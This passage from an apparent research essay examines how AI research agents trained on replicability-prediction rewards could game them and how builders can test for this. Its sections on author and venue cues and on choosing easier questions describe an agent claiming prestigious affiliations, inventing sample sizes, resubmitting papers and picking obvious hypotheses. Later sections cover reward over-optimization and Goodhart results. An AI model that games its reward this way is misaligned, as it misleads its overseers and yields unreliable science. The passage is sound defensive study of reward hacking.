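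The subfield scores are also uncertain. Wu and colleagues suggest that developmental psychology scores poorly because it is hard to recruit large samples of children under controlled conditions. But Mottelson and Kontogiorgos warned that a journal's house style can also affect its subfield's score, and in their cleaned-up version of the model, the mean for developmental psychology rose notably. The low score was therefore at least partly a product of how Wu and colleagues had built the model.

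### An author who never changes

Suppose an agent's author entry raises the score of every paper it writes by 0.05. The bonus doesn't change which of the agent's papers score best, so the agent learns nothing from it.

A constant feature can still affect training if it changes how the predictor treats other features. One tree in a random forest might first split papers by whether the first author has more than 500 citations, then consider sample size only for the less-cited authors. If the citation count entered for the agent is always above 500, that tree will ignore the sample size of the agent's papers. With enough such trees, the agent would get little reward for collecting more data.

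The bonus also matters when there is a fixed cutoff or the agent competes with somebody else. With a cutoff of 0.7, raising a paper's score from 0.68 to 0.73 would get it accepted instead of rejected. If an editor used the score to rank papers by agents and humans together, the bonus would move the agent's papers up the list for reasons unrelated to their evidence.

Builders also have to decide what to enter for an author who has no career. Entering zero publications will make the agent's work look like a student's first paper, and entering the human average will make it look like a typical professional's. If they enter the name of an AI company, the predictor may have no training papers from that institution. No evidence supports any of these choices, because all the papers in the training data had human authors. A draft with an AI author and no journal is even less like those papers than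 work from the unfamiliar journals and subfields that AI Snake Oil objected to.

Even the number of authors is ambiguous when an AI agent does the research. Altmejd and colleagues found that papers with more authors were less likely to replicate. A thousand copies of an agent could work on a paper and list themselves as one author, and the paper would then get whatever increase in score the predictor gives small teams.

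### Prestige bias in automated review

A language model that judges papers may respond to the author's university even if nobody intended it to. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prestige over merit* with ten articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They replaced the real authors with 40 invented names and paired each name in turn with Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious public universities in the same states. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then judged every combination 50 times under each of several prompts, some of which told it to act as an editor and others as a specialist reviewer.

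Attributing the same paper to a less prestigious university lowered its quality score by about 1.0% in the editor's role and 0.6% in the reviewer's, which is at most one point on a scale from 1 to 100. The reviewer's rate of recommending rejection also rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely significant difference.

Revealing an author also raised the quality scores by 1.3% and 1.0%, and reduced the reviewer's rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points. If these estimates use Harvard and Stanford as the baseline, as the description of the analysis suggests, an anonymous paper scored slightly lower than the same paper from a less prestigious university. Leaving the author blank can therefore put a paper at a disadvantage when it is compared with papers that name one.

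GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a leading journal had already accepted all ten papers, so newer models or weaker drafts might give different results. Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on borderline papers. They cite two audits with similar findings. In one, language models rated more than 1,000 economics papers and gave the same papers higher ratings with the names of elite institutions and top male authors than without names. The other tested nine models on machine-learning papers and found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions.

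Like the rewriting experiments, these audits measured ratings of quality, not predicted replication. Wu and colleagues found no relationship between university prestige and predicted replication, so a builder who used one of these language models to judge replicability could be rewarding prestige, which has no known connection to replicability.

One remedy is to remove the author's name and university from every paper. Howell and colleagues prefer this to telling the model to be fair, because other researchers have found that such instructions work unreliably. In their own experiment, however, GPT-4o-mini could still identify who wrote six of the ten papers after the names were removed, probably because earlier versions had been in its training data. The team had to alter the titles and abstracts to prevent this. A paper that an agent has just written can't be in the judge's training data,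 but the agent could reveal an affiliation in the text, for instance by thanking a Harvard laboratory.

### When an agent can change its author or venue

An agent that controls the author line can raise its score by naming a better-known university, without improving the manuscript. The effect in Howell and colleagues' experiment was small, but an agent trained with reinforcement learning can easily learn to make a change that takes no work and consistently raises the score.

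Adding a human co-author may or may not improve a study. A scientist with 30 years of experience might notice that a questionnaire is misleading and have the agent replace it, or might contribute only a name. A predictor that used the co-author's citation record would score the paper the same in either case, so the predictor's builder would need evidence of what the co-author did, such as a dated review and the changes that followed.

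Agents could also build their own publication records. Scientists need years to do this, but an agent might write a hundred papers in a week, and other agents could cite them. Dougherty and Horne note that researchers can easily find advice on gaming citation counts, and that the counts vary with features such as a title's length and whether it contains a colon. A record built over a scientist's career is some evidence about their work, but the same numbers would be much weaker evidence about the work of an agent that acquired them in a month.

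An agent can easily game venue if the predictor uses the journal named on a draft, since the agent can name any journal. Acceptance is harder to get, but the agent can keep submitting. If a weak paper has a 10% chance at each journal, and the decisions are independent, ten submissions give it a 65% chance of being accepted. Peer review is inconsistent enough to make this worth trying. Dougherty and Horne describe an experiment in which researchers changed the authors' names on 12 published psychology articles and resubmitted them. Most were rejected for serious methodological errors. A predictor should therefore consider how many journals have rejected a paper as well as which one accepted it.

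### Why interactions replicate less often

If tutoring helps weak students more than strong ones, that difference is an interaction. In Altmejd and colleagues' data, 8 of 41 interactions replicated (20%), compared with 48 of the 90 other effects (53%). Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a large gap in samples of this size.

Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose that tutoring raises test scores by 0.5 standard deviations among weak students and 0.3 among strong ones, for an average of 0.4. A study of 196 students, half of them weak and half of each group tutored, has an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. The interaction is the difference between the two groups' effects, 0.2, which is half the average effect. Its standard error is twice as large because estimating it means comparing four groups of 49 students instead of two groups of 98. The study would have only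 about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and would need 16 times as many students, or about 3,100, to raise that chance to 80%.

Researchers can also search for interactions when their original idea fails. Altmejd and colleagues note that a study designed to find a main effect, the overall effect of a single variable, often ends up reporting that the effect exists in only part of the data. If researchers test for interactions by splitting a sample in ten independent ways, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one that is significant even if none is real.

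A failed replication doesn't show that an interaction was false. To reach significance in the tutoring study, the estimated interaction would have to be at least 0.56, nearly three times its true size. A replication team that assumed the true size was 0.56 would calculate that 535 students gave it 90% power, but it would detect the true interaction only about 21% of the time. This is close to the 20% replication rate that Altmejd and colleagues observed, so many of the interactions that failed to replicate could have been real but smaller than the original estimates.

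Interactions also account for some of the difference between fields. If the replication rates above applied in both fields, social psychology's larger share of interactions would give it a replication rate of about 38%, compared with 44% for cognitive psychology. That would account for 6 percentage points of the 25-point gap the Open Science Collaboration found. Other differences, such as effect size, would have to explain the rest.

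### How easier questions change what an agent learns

An agent that stopped studying interactions would probably see more of its findings replicate. The improvement would be real, since another team could rerun the studies and get the same results. But a school that can afford to tutor only 50 students needs to know which students would benefit most, and it can't learn that from an estimate of the average effect.

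The agent could study interactions reliably by recruiting more participants. But at the $16 per person that Wehr and colleagues paid, the study of the interaction would cost about $50,000, compared with about $3,100 for the study of the average effect. If both findings earned the same reward, the agent would have little reason to study the interaction.

The lower scores for experiments could similarly encourage an agent to run surveys instead. Suppose surveys repeatedly find that people who sleep longer are in a better mood. The finding might replicate every time without showing that more sleep improves mood, because an illness could cause both short sleep and low mood. An experiment that randomly assigned people different bedtimes could answer the causal question, even if its result were less likely to replicate. Uzzi suggests that experiments score poorly partly because researchers leave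 non-significant ones unpublished and partly because many participants are undergraduates from a single university. An agent could address both problems by reporting every experiment and recruiting more widely, but switching to surveys might raise its score with less effort.

An agent could also test claims that almost everyone already believes. The table compares an unlikely hypothesis with an obvious one, again assuming 80% power, a significance threshold of 0.05 and replications with 90% power.

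| | Unlikely hypothesis | Obvious hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is true before the study | 10% | 95% |
| Probability after a significant result | 64% | 99.7% |
| Chance that the result replicates | 59% | 90% |

A positive result for an obvious hypothesis is much more likely to replicate than one for an unlikely hypothesis, but it barely changes what anyone should believe. A positive result for an unlikely hypothesis can move it from probably false to probably true. An agent rewarded only for replication would therefore choose to test obvious hypotheses, though most people would learn more from tests of unlikely ones.

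The causal test described earlier would not detect this problem, because changing the type of claim does change the chance of replication. Miller and colleagues' measure would also count the change as an improvement if replication was the outcome of interest. But people want more from research than replication, so a builder who lets an agent choose its questions needs a separate judgment of how useful each question is, made before anyone knows the results. Reviewers of Registered Reports already make such judgments.

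### Comparing agents across fields and training one within a field

Suppose 45% of one agent's findings in cognitive psychology replicate, and 35% of another agent's findings in social psychology do. Someone deciding which findings to rely on should use those rates as they are, because doing well for a difficult field doesn't make an agent's findings more reliable. But judging which agent is the better researcher requires allowing for the field. The Open Science Collaboration found that, for studies by human researchers, 50% replicated in cognitive psychology and 25% in social psychology, so the agent in social psychology did better than its field's average and the other did worse.

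This adjustment requires reliable replication rates for each field, which few fields have. Researchers would need about 88 independent replications per field to have 80% power to distinguish a replication rate of 42.5% from one of 63.1%, the two ends of SCORE's range. The 274 claims that SCORE tested would be enough for only three fields, even if every claim were independent. Questions also vary in difficulty within a field, so an agent that tested only main effects could still look better than one that studied interactions. Giving both agents the same questions would avoid both problems, but it wouldn't measure how well they choose questions.

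A builder training an agent within one field needs a predictor that can distinguish stronger from weaker studies in that field. Accuracy across several fields doesn't guarantee this. If a test set had equal numbers of studies from two fields, and half the findings replicated in one field and a quarter in the other, a predictor that used only the field would have an AUC of 0.63. That is close to the median of 0.66 in the second round of the Center for Open Science's challenge. Within either field, however, the predictor would give every study the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5 and an agent trained in that field would learn nothing from it. Builders should therefore calculate the AUC separately for each field where they plan to train an agent.

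The people training the agent should also compare its attempts at one assigned question with each other, rather than with its attempts at different questions. Every attempt then faces the same difficulty, so the agent can't raise its reward by finding an easier topic. Someone still has to check that each paper answers the assigned question. Otherwise, an agent asked whether tutoring helps weak students more than strong ones could instead report that tutoring helps students on average, and earn a higher score.

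## Tests that show which cues a score rewards

Before using a predictor as a reward, a builder needs to know how much an agent could raise its score by changing each cue, and whether the change would improve the science. Evaluations of predictors usually report accuracy on unseen papers, and sometimes which features matter most. These results describe papers as human authors left them, so they don't show the effects of an agent's changes. Three experiments can provide better evidence. An edit test changes a cue but not the study, an improvement test makes the study itself stronger, and in a selection test, an agent searches for high scores and researchers then try to replicate what it found.

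### What feature importance and accuracy leave out

A feature can be easy to exploit even when its importance is low, meaning that removing it hardly lowers accuracy. Suppose a score falls by 0.002 for each page of a paper. If most papers differ by about five pages, length moves their scores by only 0.01, and removing length as a feature hardly affects accuracy. But an agent that cuts a 35-page paper to five pages gains 0.06. Importance can also be low because two features carry the same information, as the p-value and post-hoc power do. High importance doesn't show whether raising the feature would improve the evidence.

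Accuracy has a different weakness because it averages over papers an agent would never submit. For example, a trick might earn the highest scores but appear in only 1% of papers, none of which replicate. If half of all papers replicate and the AUC would otherwise be 0.75, the trick lowers it only to 0.735. But suppose an agent writes 100 papers, each with a 1% chance of containing the trick, and submits the one with the highest score. The submitted paper then has a 63% chance of containing the trick.

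This procedure is called best-of-n selection, where n is the number of candidates. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express its result as a weighted average:

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du

Here u is a candidate's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, Q(u) is the average true quality of candidates at that rank, and V(n) is the average true quality of the winner among n candidates. With 64 candidates, nearly half the weight in V(n) falls on the top 1% of scores. In one simulation, a score had a rank accuracy of 83%, but selecting hard on it made the results worse.

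Old papers also can't show how an agent will change the papers that the predictor has to score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang criticize tests on fixed datasets for a similar reason. In their example, a simulated recommendation system, the designers underestimate how addictive the content is. Measured satisfaction correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction across the settings, but the setting with the highest measured satisfaction had a true satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

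### The edit test

The edit test needs the predictor, a cue to examine and a few hundred papers, preferably including the agent's own drafts.

1. A language model writes two versions of each paper, one with a high value of the cue and one with a low value.
2. Software checks that the claims, numbers and tables match, and a person reads a sample for changes in meaning.
3. The builder scores both versions and subtracts the low version's score from the high version's.

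The test measures the average change in score and the share of papers that the edit moves past any cutoff. The edit doesn't change the data or analysis, so the claim is as likely to replicate as before, and nobody has to run a replication. The average change should be zero for a cosmetic cue. In the invented example of detailed wording, it would be 0.35.

If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.10, 200 papers are enough to detect an average shift of about 0.02. The 400 versions would cost $100 at the $0.25 per rewrite that Baumann and colleagues paid.

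Both versions should be rewrites, because a comparison with the original would mix the effect of the cue with the effect of having a language model rewrite the paper. An experiment by Gui and colleagues shows how a side effect of an edit can mislead. They took 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems and changed only what a reward model saw. When the model saw the questions, selecting from more answers improved the results up to 64 answers, but when the questions were removed, selecting from more than four made the results worse. This decline was no longer significant when the team masked each question and left its place in the input, so the missing information alone did not explain the failure.

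A builder can run the same test on numbers. Changing the reported sample size from 50 to 500, without changing the data, shows how much an agent could raise its score by lying about the sample size.

The test has serious limitations. A predictor that gave every paper 0.5 would pass perfectly. Editing one cue at a time can also miss combinations. For example, a random forest might reward short papers only when the sample is small, and 20 cues make 190 pairs to check. The test also covers only the cues its builder thought of, and an agent in training can stumble on others.

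### The improvement test

A useful score also has to rise when the research gets better. To test whether it rises with sample size, a builder needs a set of hypotheses whose analyses are fixed in advance.

1. The builder randomly assigns each hypothesis to a small study or a large one.
2. The agent writes up every significant result from the same template, and the predictor scores it.
3. A team that doesn't know which group a result came from replicates results from both groups in the same way.

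The test gives the difference in average score and the difference in replication rate. If one hypothesis in ten is true, raising statistical power from 20% to 80% should raise the replication rate of significant findings from 29% to 59%. A score that rises by 30 percentage points gives the agent the right credit for this improvement, but if the score rises by only 5, the agent has little reason to run the larger study.

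Together, this result and the edit test show which change an agent would choose. If rewriting a paper adds 0.10 to its score for $0.25, and recruiting 150 more participants adds the same amount for $2,400, the agent will rewrite the paper.

Forty replications per group would usually be enough to show that the replication rate had risen, but the estimated increase would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. With 200 per group, the margin would fall to 9. Collecting new data would make the test very expensive. Only 65 of every 1,000 small studies in this example would give a significant result, so the builder would need to run more than 600 studies to find 40 results to replicate.

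A cheaper design could use an existing dataset with thousands of participants. For each hypothesis, the builder would draw either a small or a large sample for the study and reserve other participants for the replication. This would test whether the finding was a fluke of sampling, but not whether it holds in another population.

The improvement test covers only the route the builder chose, so a test of larger samples won't show the effect of searching for low p-values. The improvement test also doesn't show what the agent would do if it could choose freely.

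### The selection test

In the selection test, the agent can do anything it could do in training, including choosing its questions, trying different analyses and rewording its papers.

1. The agent produces 5,000 papers while trying to raise its score.
2. The builder selects the 500 with the highest scores and records their predicted probabilities.
3. The builder draws 100 of the 500 at random, so that nobody can favour claims that are easy to replicate.
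4. A team that hasn't seen the scores replicates the 100 claims on new data, with the analyses fixed in advance.
5. The builder compares the average prediction with the share that replicated.

Suppose the 100 claims have an average predicted probability of 80%, and 55 replicate. The calculation is

gap = 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25

standard error = √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.05

approximate 95% interval = 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.05, or 0.15 to 0.35

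The predictor therefore overstated the replication rate by about 25 percentage points, with an interval from 15 to 35. If its predictions had been right, about 80 claims would have replicated, with a standard deviation of no more than 4, so chance is very unlikely to explain why only 55 did. If there had been only 20 claims and 11 had replicated, the gap would still be 25 points, but the interval would run from 3 to 47.

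The formula assumes that the outcomes are independent. If many claims came from the same simulator or group of participants, and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.05, the 100 claims would carry as much information as about 17 independent ones, and the interval would run from 1 to 49 points.

Replications can also be wrong. At 90% power, they miss one true claim in ten, and they confirm about 2.5% of false ones. The comparison is still valid if the predictor was trained on replications of similar quality, because its probabilities already account for these errors. But replications with lower power can make a good predictor look inaccurate. At 90% power, a predicted success rate of 80% implies that about 89% of the claims are true. If the team's replications had only 60% power, about 53% would succeed even if the predictor were exactly right, so low power could explain the whole 25-point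 gap.

A control group helps detect this. The same team could replicate 100 claims from papers the agent wrote before it had access to the score. If the predictor gave these an average of 50% and 48 replicated, the gap would be only 2 points. The other 23 points, with an interval from about 9 to 37, would be due to optimizing for the score. If the replications had only 60% power, about 34 of the control claims would replicate, and the builder would know that something was wrong with the replications or the predictor's calibration.

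A large gap doesn't identify the cue responsible, so the builder would have to return to the edit test and try features that are unusually common in the selected papers. A small gap is reassuring only for that agent and that amount of selection. For example, a small gap among the top tenth of papers reveals little about the highest-scoring paper in 1,000. The agent could also produce a small gap by testing obvious claims.

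Gui and colleagues tested a similar audit on tasks whose answers a computer can check. They used half of each dataset to see whether the four highest-scoring of 32 answers were worse than average and, if so, to set a limit on n. They then checked on the other half whether the limit helped. The audit reliably predicted where a limit would help, but ordinary rank accuracy predicted this about as well. The highest-scoring answers were rarely worse than average, and every such case was in code generation.

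### Measuring over-optimization with a simulated judge

Testing many amounts of selection against human judgments would be expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a "gold" language model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

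They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n selection, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly true quality rises at first, and β how strongly further optimization works against it. Each method has its own coefficients. For example, if best-of-n had α = 1 and β = 0.2 (invented values), quality would peak at about 1,400 candidates with a gain of 1.25. Doubling β would move the peak to 12 candidates and halve the gain. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and the formula then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

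Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. This threshold may not apply to replicability predictors, which learn from replication outcomes rather than comparisons between two chatbot answers, but Wu and colleagues had only 388 training papers. The team that tested the proxies also calculated that retraining the proxy on fresh labels during reinforcement learning should reduce over-optimization, but did not test this. For a replicability predictor, fresh labels would mean new replications of the agent's papers.

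*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how quality can rise and then fall as a proxy chooses from more answers. A generator produces a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy correctly ranks the good answer above the mediocre one but gives the bad one the highest score. A single answer has an average quality of 0.74. Choosing the best-scoring of four raises this to 0.84, because the chosen answer is usually good. Choosing from 100 lowers it to 0.47, because at least one of them is probably bad and the proxy scores it highest.

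Gao and colleagues could not find a simple law for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the same law held for training on replication outcomes, going from 400 outcomes to 40,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about a third. In the main experiment, ln M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. They have not yet tested the law on human preferences or on a model trained with reinforcement learning.

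*Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal writing, is closer to the problem of cosmetic cues. It used reinforcement learning to reward surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so a builder watching only the proxy would have seen steady progress.

Recent work also tries to limit the damage without replacing the proxy. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, recommend using some true outcomes to choose n, or selecting at random with better odds for higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied this kind of random selection to models that control robots. With 75 candidates, it found only a modest benefit, and no single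 setting worked best throughout. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of unusual outputs, and its results kept improving as n grew. But in research, that penalty could also discourage original methods.

### Why the largest errors matter most

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that selecting strongly on a score can be harmful when its errors are heavy-tailed. An extreme score could come from high quality or from a large error. Very large errors are so rare under a normal distribution that a higher score still indicates higher quality, but a heavy-tailed distribution produces enough of them that they become the more likely explanation for an extreme score.

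Gui and colleagues prove what happens in the limit when true quality has a maximum. In the first three rows, the size of the error does not depend on quality.

| Distribution of errors | Effect of selecting from more and more candidates |
|---|---|
| Normal | Average quality keeps rising toward the maximum |
| Laplace, with somewhat heavier tails | Average quality rises, then levels off |
| Student's t, with very heavy tails | Average quality eventually falls back to that of a random candidate |
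| Normal, but most variable for poor candidates | Average quality can fall below that of a random candidate |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a related result for reinforcement learning. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, but if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an enormous reward despite this penalty and be no more useful than before. The two reward models that Kwa et al. tested appeared to have light-tailed scores, which suggests but doesn't prove that their errors are light-tailed too. Best-of-n may be safer in some cases, since *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that it avoids the severe form of this failure for a class of moderately heavy tails.

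El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide to how selective one can be when a score's errors are heavy-tailed. If the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting less than about the top half can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume that errors are independent of quality, which is unlikely to hold for replicability scores because weak studies have the most to gain from polishing.

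*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that quality and error are independent. When both are normally distributed and quality varies more than error, selecting on the score still improves quality, even if the two are correlated. But the paper gives another case in which selection drives quality to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. The shape of the tail therefore isn't enough to show that a score is safe.

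Limiting a score to values between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem either. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. But best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so squeezing every score into a narrower range leaves the same paper on top. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) defines a heavy tail for bounded scores as many outputs scoring near the maximum, where a predictor has little room to distinguish them.

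A builder can look for a decline by repeating the selection test on the top half, top tenth and top hundredth of papers. Replication rates of 60%, 70% and 50%, respectively, would suggest that selecting only the top hundredth goes too far. Reliably distinguishing 70% from 50% would take about 90 replications at each level.

Stopping at the first decline isn't always best, because true quality can rise again. Khalaf and colleagues conclude that, under their conditions, true quality either moves in one direction or reverses once as selection increases. Gui and colleagues show that it can reverse as many times as Q(u) does. In numerical calculations with one kind of error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that quality rose, fell and then rose again, though they caution that the calculations may be unreliable.

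### Training a score to ignore cosmetic changes

If an edit test finds that wording affects a score, the builder can try to train the effect away. Victor Veitch and colleagues described the goal in 2021 as counterfactual invariance. A predictor f has this property for a cue if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for any two values of the cue, z and z′. X(z) is the paper as it would read if the cue had the value z and everything the cue doesn't affect stayed the same. For wording, this means that a vague version and a detailed version of the same study must get the same score.

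Invariance can reduce accuracy on old papers. In the example where wording was the only cue, an invariant predictor would have to score every paper equally, so its AUC would be 0.5 instead of 0.68. The extra accuracy from wording would become useless once an agent started rewriting papers, but a builder who compared the models only on old papers would still choose the one that relies on wording. A predictor also needs other cues that respond to real improvements.

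*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that trains reward models for both properties. A language model lists qualities that should matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites the answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also learns to score two answers as a tie when they are paired with an unrelated question, since neither answers it. This discourages it from rewarding features such as length or formatting.

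The team compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial training pairs, in six settings on a standard test called RewardBench. Crome's average accuracy was 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points higher, and its accuracy on safety questions was 6.5 to 12.4 points higher. However, its accuracy was lower on ordinary chat in five of the six settings, and on difficult chat in three. In one setting, the team also applied 23 kinds of edit meant to preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text, and Crome did better on 21 of them.

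Crome also did well in best-of-n selection. With 32 candidates, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and an ordinary reward model's choice 22% of the time, with the rest tied. But GPT-4 may share some of the biases that Crome should remove. The training data have a similar weakness, because a language model identifies which qualities matter and may change other things while rewriting. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that even a paraphrase can accidentally alter an answer's content.

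For a replicability predictor, the tied pairs are easy to make, since two descriptions of one study should get the same score. The better-and-worse pairs are harder, because a language model can make an answer more accurate by correcting a fact, but it can't enlarge a study by changing the reported sample size. The builder could instead take a dataset of 400 people and run the same planned analysis on all of them and on a random 100. The larger sample gives stronger evidence on average, but in a single pair the smaller sample may happen to give a lower p-value, so the training label should come from replication rates across many such pairs.

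### What these methods have been used on

The experiments on over-optimization and paired edits used chatbots, legal answers, robots, maths and code, not replicability predictors. The closest precedents for the edit test are experiments that rewrote research papers and measured quality ratings.

Altmejd et al. and the Center for Open Science have done part of the selection test by comparing predictions with later outcomes, but only for papers written by humans. Adding an agent that searches for high scores is still a proposal, and so are the improvement test and training on paired studies.

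The edit test is practical almost anywhere because it takes only rewriting and scoring. The selection test is much harder to use during training because replications are slow, and training may have changed the agent long before the results arrive. But in computational research, where the environment can generate new data and rerun an analysis within hours, a builder could repeat the selection test as the agent learns.

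## Which features to drop, hold fixed or audit

An edit test might show that detailed wording adds ten points to a paper's score, although the study is the same. To stop an agent from exploiting this feature, the builder can drop it, hold it fixed or audit it. Dropping the feature removes it from the predictor's inputs in both training and scoring. Holding it fixed gives every paper the same value in scoring, even if the value varied in training. Auditing it means counting it only when somebody can check it. The builder can check every paper, or check a random share and penalize false reports.

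If raising a feature makes a finding more likely to replicate, the builder should audit it if possible, because dropping it would remove a reason to do better research. If an agent can raise a feature without improving the evidence, the builder should drop it or hold it fixed so that raising it doesn't increase the score. The builder should also drop or hold fixed features that describe the author or field, because they can distort the score even when the agent never changes them.

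| Feature family | What it tells | What it costs an agent to change | What a builder can verify | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and style | Perhaps how confident the authors were | About $0.25 per rewrite | Whether stated facts match the data, but not whether the tone is deserved | Hold fixed, by rewriting every paper the same way |
| Preregistration | Whether a plan limited the choice of analysis | Seconds, for a vague plan or one of many | When the agent filed each plan and when it first saw the data | Audit |
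| Open data and code | Whether others can reproduce the numbers | Little, if the agent invents the data | Whether the code runs and where the data came from | Audit; a failure loses the reward, but a pass earns no bonus |
| P-value and effect size | Strength of the evidence, if the analysis was planned | Less than $12 to try 700 models | The result of the same program on sealed or new data | Audit, and score the verified value |
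| Number of participants | Statistical power | About $16 per real person, nothing for an invented one | Payment records and the number of independent people | Audit |
| Random seeds | How much results vary between training runs | Minutes of computing per run | All the results, if the environment draws the seeds | Audit, and score the precision instead of the count |
| Author and university | The record of a human team | Nothing, if the agent writes the author line | Who took part, but rarely what they contributed | Hold fixed |
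| Venue | Mostly the field, and perhaps editorial standards | Nothing to name a journal, some time to keep submitting | Acceptances and rejections | Drop, if the model already includes the field |
| Field | Typical effect sizes and designs | Nothing, if the agent chooses its questions | Whether the paper answers the assigned question | Hold fixed |
| Type of claim | How much data the claim needs | Nothing, if the agent chooses its questions | Whether the main test is an interaction | Hold fixed, and judge separately how useful the question is |

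How to treat a feature depends on the environment. A builder who can't see an agent's experiments can't verify its sample sizes, so they would have to treat the reported sizes as a cosmetic feature.

### Why dropping a feature can fail

Altmejd and colleagues warn that if gender is removed, other features can carry the same information. The same problem applies to gaming. If a builder deletes the count of certainty words but keeps the word embeddings, an agent that adds "clearly" and "always" to its paper will still change the embeddings, so its score may still rise. To remove the incentive, the builder has to drop every input that the edit affects.

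Designers of criminal justice algorithms have much more experience with dropping features. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) reviewed eight widely used algorithms, including ones that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. None used race as an input, but all of them used the current offence or criminal history, which are almost certainly correlated with race. Some designers also removed inputs correlated with race. The US Parole Commission, for example, dropped age, employment and education from its risk score because they were so closely related to race. But nearly every input has some correlation with race, so removing all the correlated inputs would leave almost nothing to predict with.

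The accuracy lost by dropping a single feature varies. Virginia's sentencing commission reported that its model lost some predictive power without race, while a study of violence among psychiatric patients found only a trivial loss. A small loss can be a warning that the remaining features already carry the same information. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, gives algorithms for finding the parts of a regression that closely track an excluded variable. Someone building a replicability predictor could start more simply by trying to predict the dropped feature from the remaining ones.

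Dropping a feature can also distort the weights of the others, even if the agent never tries to exploit the score.

### Keeping a feature in training as a control

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 papers from two fields, studies with large samples replicate 10 percentage points more often than studies with small ones within each field. The social psychology studies replicate less often than those in the other field but usually have larger samples.

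| | Small sample | Large sample |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive psychology | 400 papers, 50% replicate | 100 papers, 60% replicate |
| Social psychology | 100 papers, 25% replicate | 400 papers, 35% replicate |
| Both fields | 500 papers, 45% replicate | 500 papers, 40% replicate |

A regression on both variables recovers the pattern exactly:

replication rate = 50 + 10 × large − 25 × social

Here "large" is 1 for a large sample and 0 for a small one, and "social" is 1 for social psychology and 0 for cognitive psychology. If the builder drops "social", the regression uses only the bottom row of the table, and large samples appear to reduce the replication rate by 5 points. An agent trained on that score would learn to run smaller studies.

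Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and it follows a simple formula. If b is the coefficient of the variable that stays, c is the coefficient of the dropped one, and δ is the slope from regressing the dropped variable on the one that stays, then

coefficient after dropping = b + c × δ

Social psychology accounts for 80% of the large studies and 20% of the small ones, so δ is 0.6 and the coefficient is 10 − 25 × 0.6 = −5. Dropping a feature leaves the other weights unchanged only if c or δ is zero.

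The builder can avoid the bias by keeping the field in the regression and entering the same value for every paper at scoring time. With "social" set to 0.5, a small study scores 37.5% and a large one 47.5%, whichever field it comes from. A different constant would move both scores by the same amount, so the agent would still gain 10 points from the larger sample. The constant matters if someone reads the score as a probability, and a builder who trains an agent in one field should enter that field's value.

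A Pennsylvania commission did much the same when it designed a risk scale for sentencing. According to Yang and Dobbie, it included race and county to estimate the effects of the other factors, but left race and county out of the scale. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that eliminates proxy effects and maintains accuracy better than banning the contentious variables. They demonstrate it with data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers.

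A control corrects only for the feature it measures. If careful researchers recruit more people and also do everything else better, some of the 10 points come from their care, and an agent that only recruits more people will gain fewer than 10. An improvement test can detect this, unlike a regression on old papers.

Fixing a feature is also more complicated in a random forest, because the chosen value can make a tree ignore other features. In the earlier example, a tree ignored sample size when the citation count was high. The builder could instead score each paper several times, using a different value for the fixed feature each time, and average the results.

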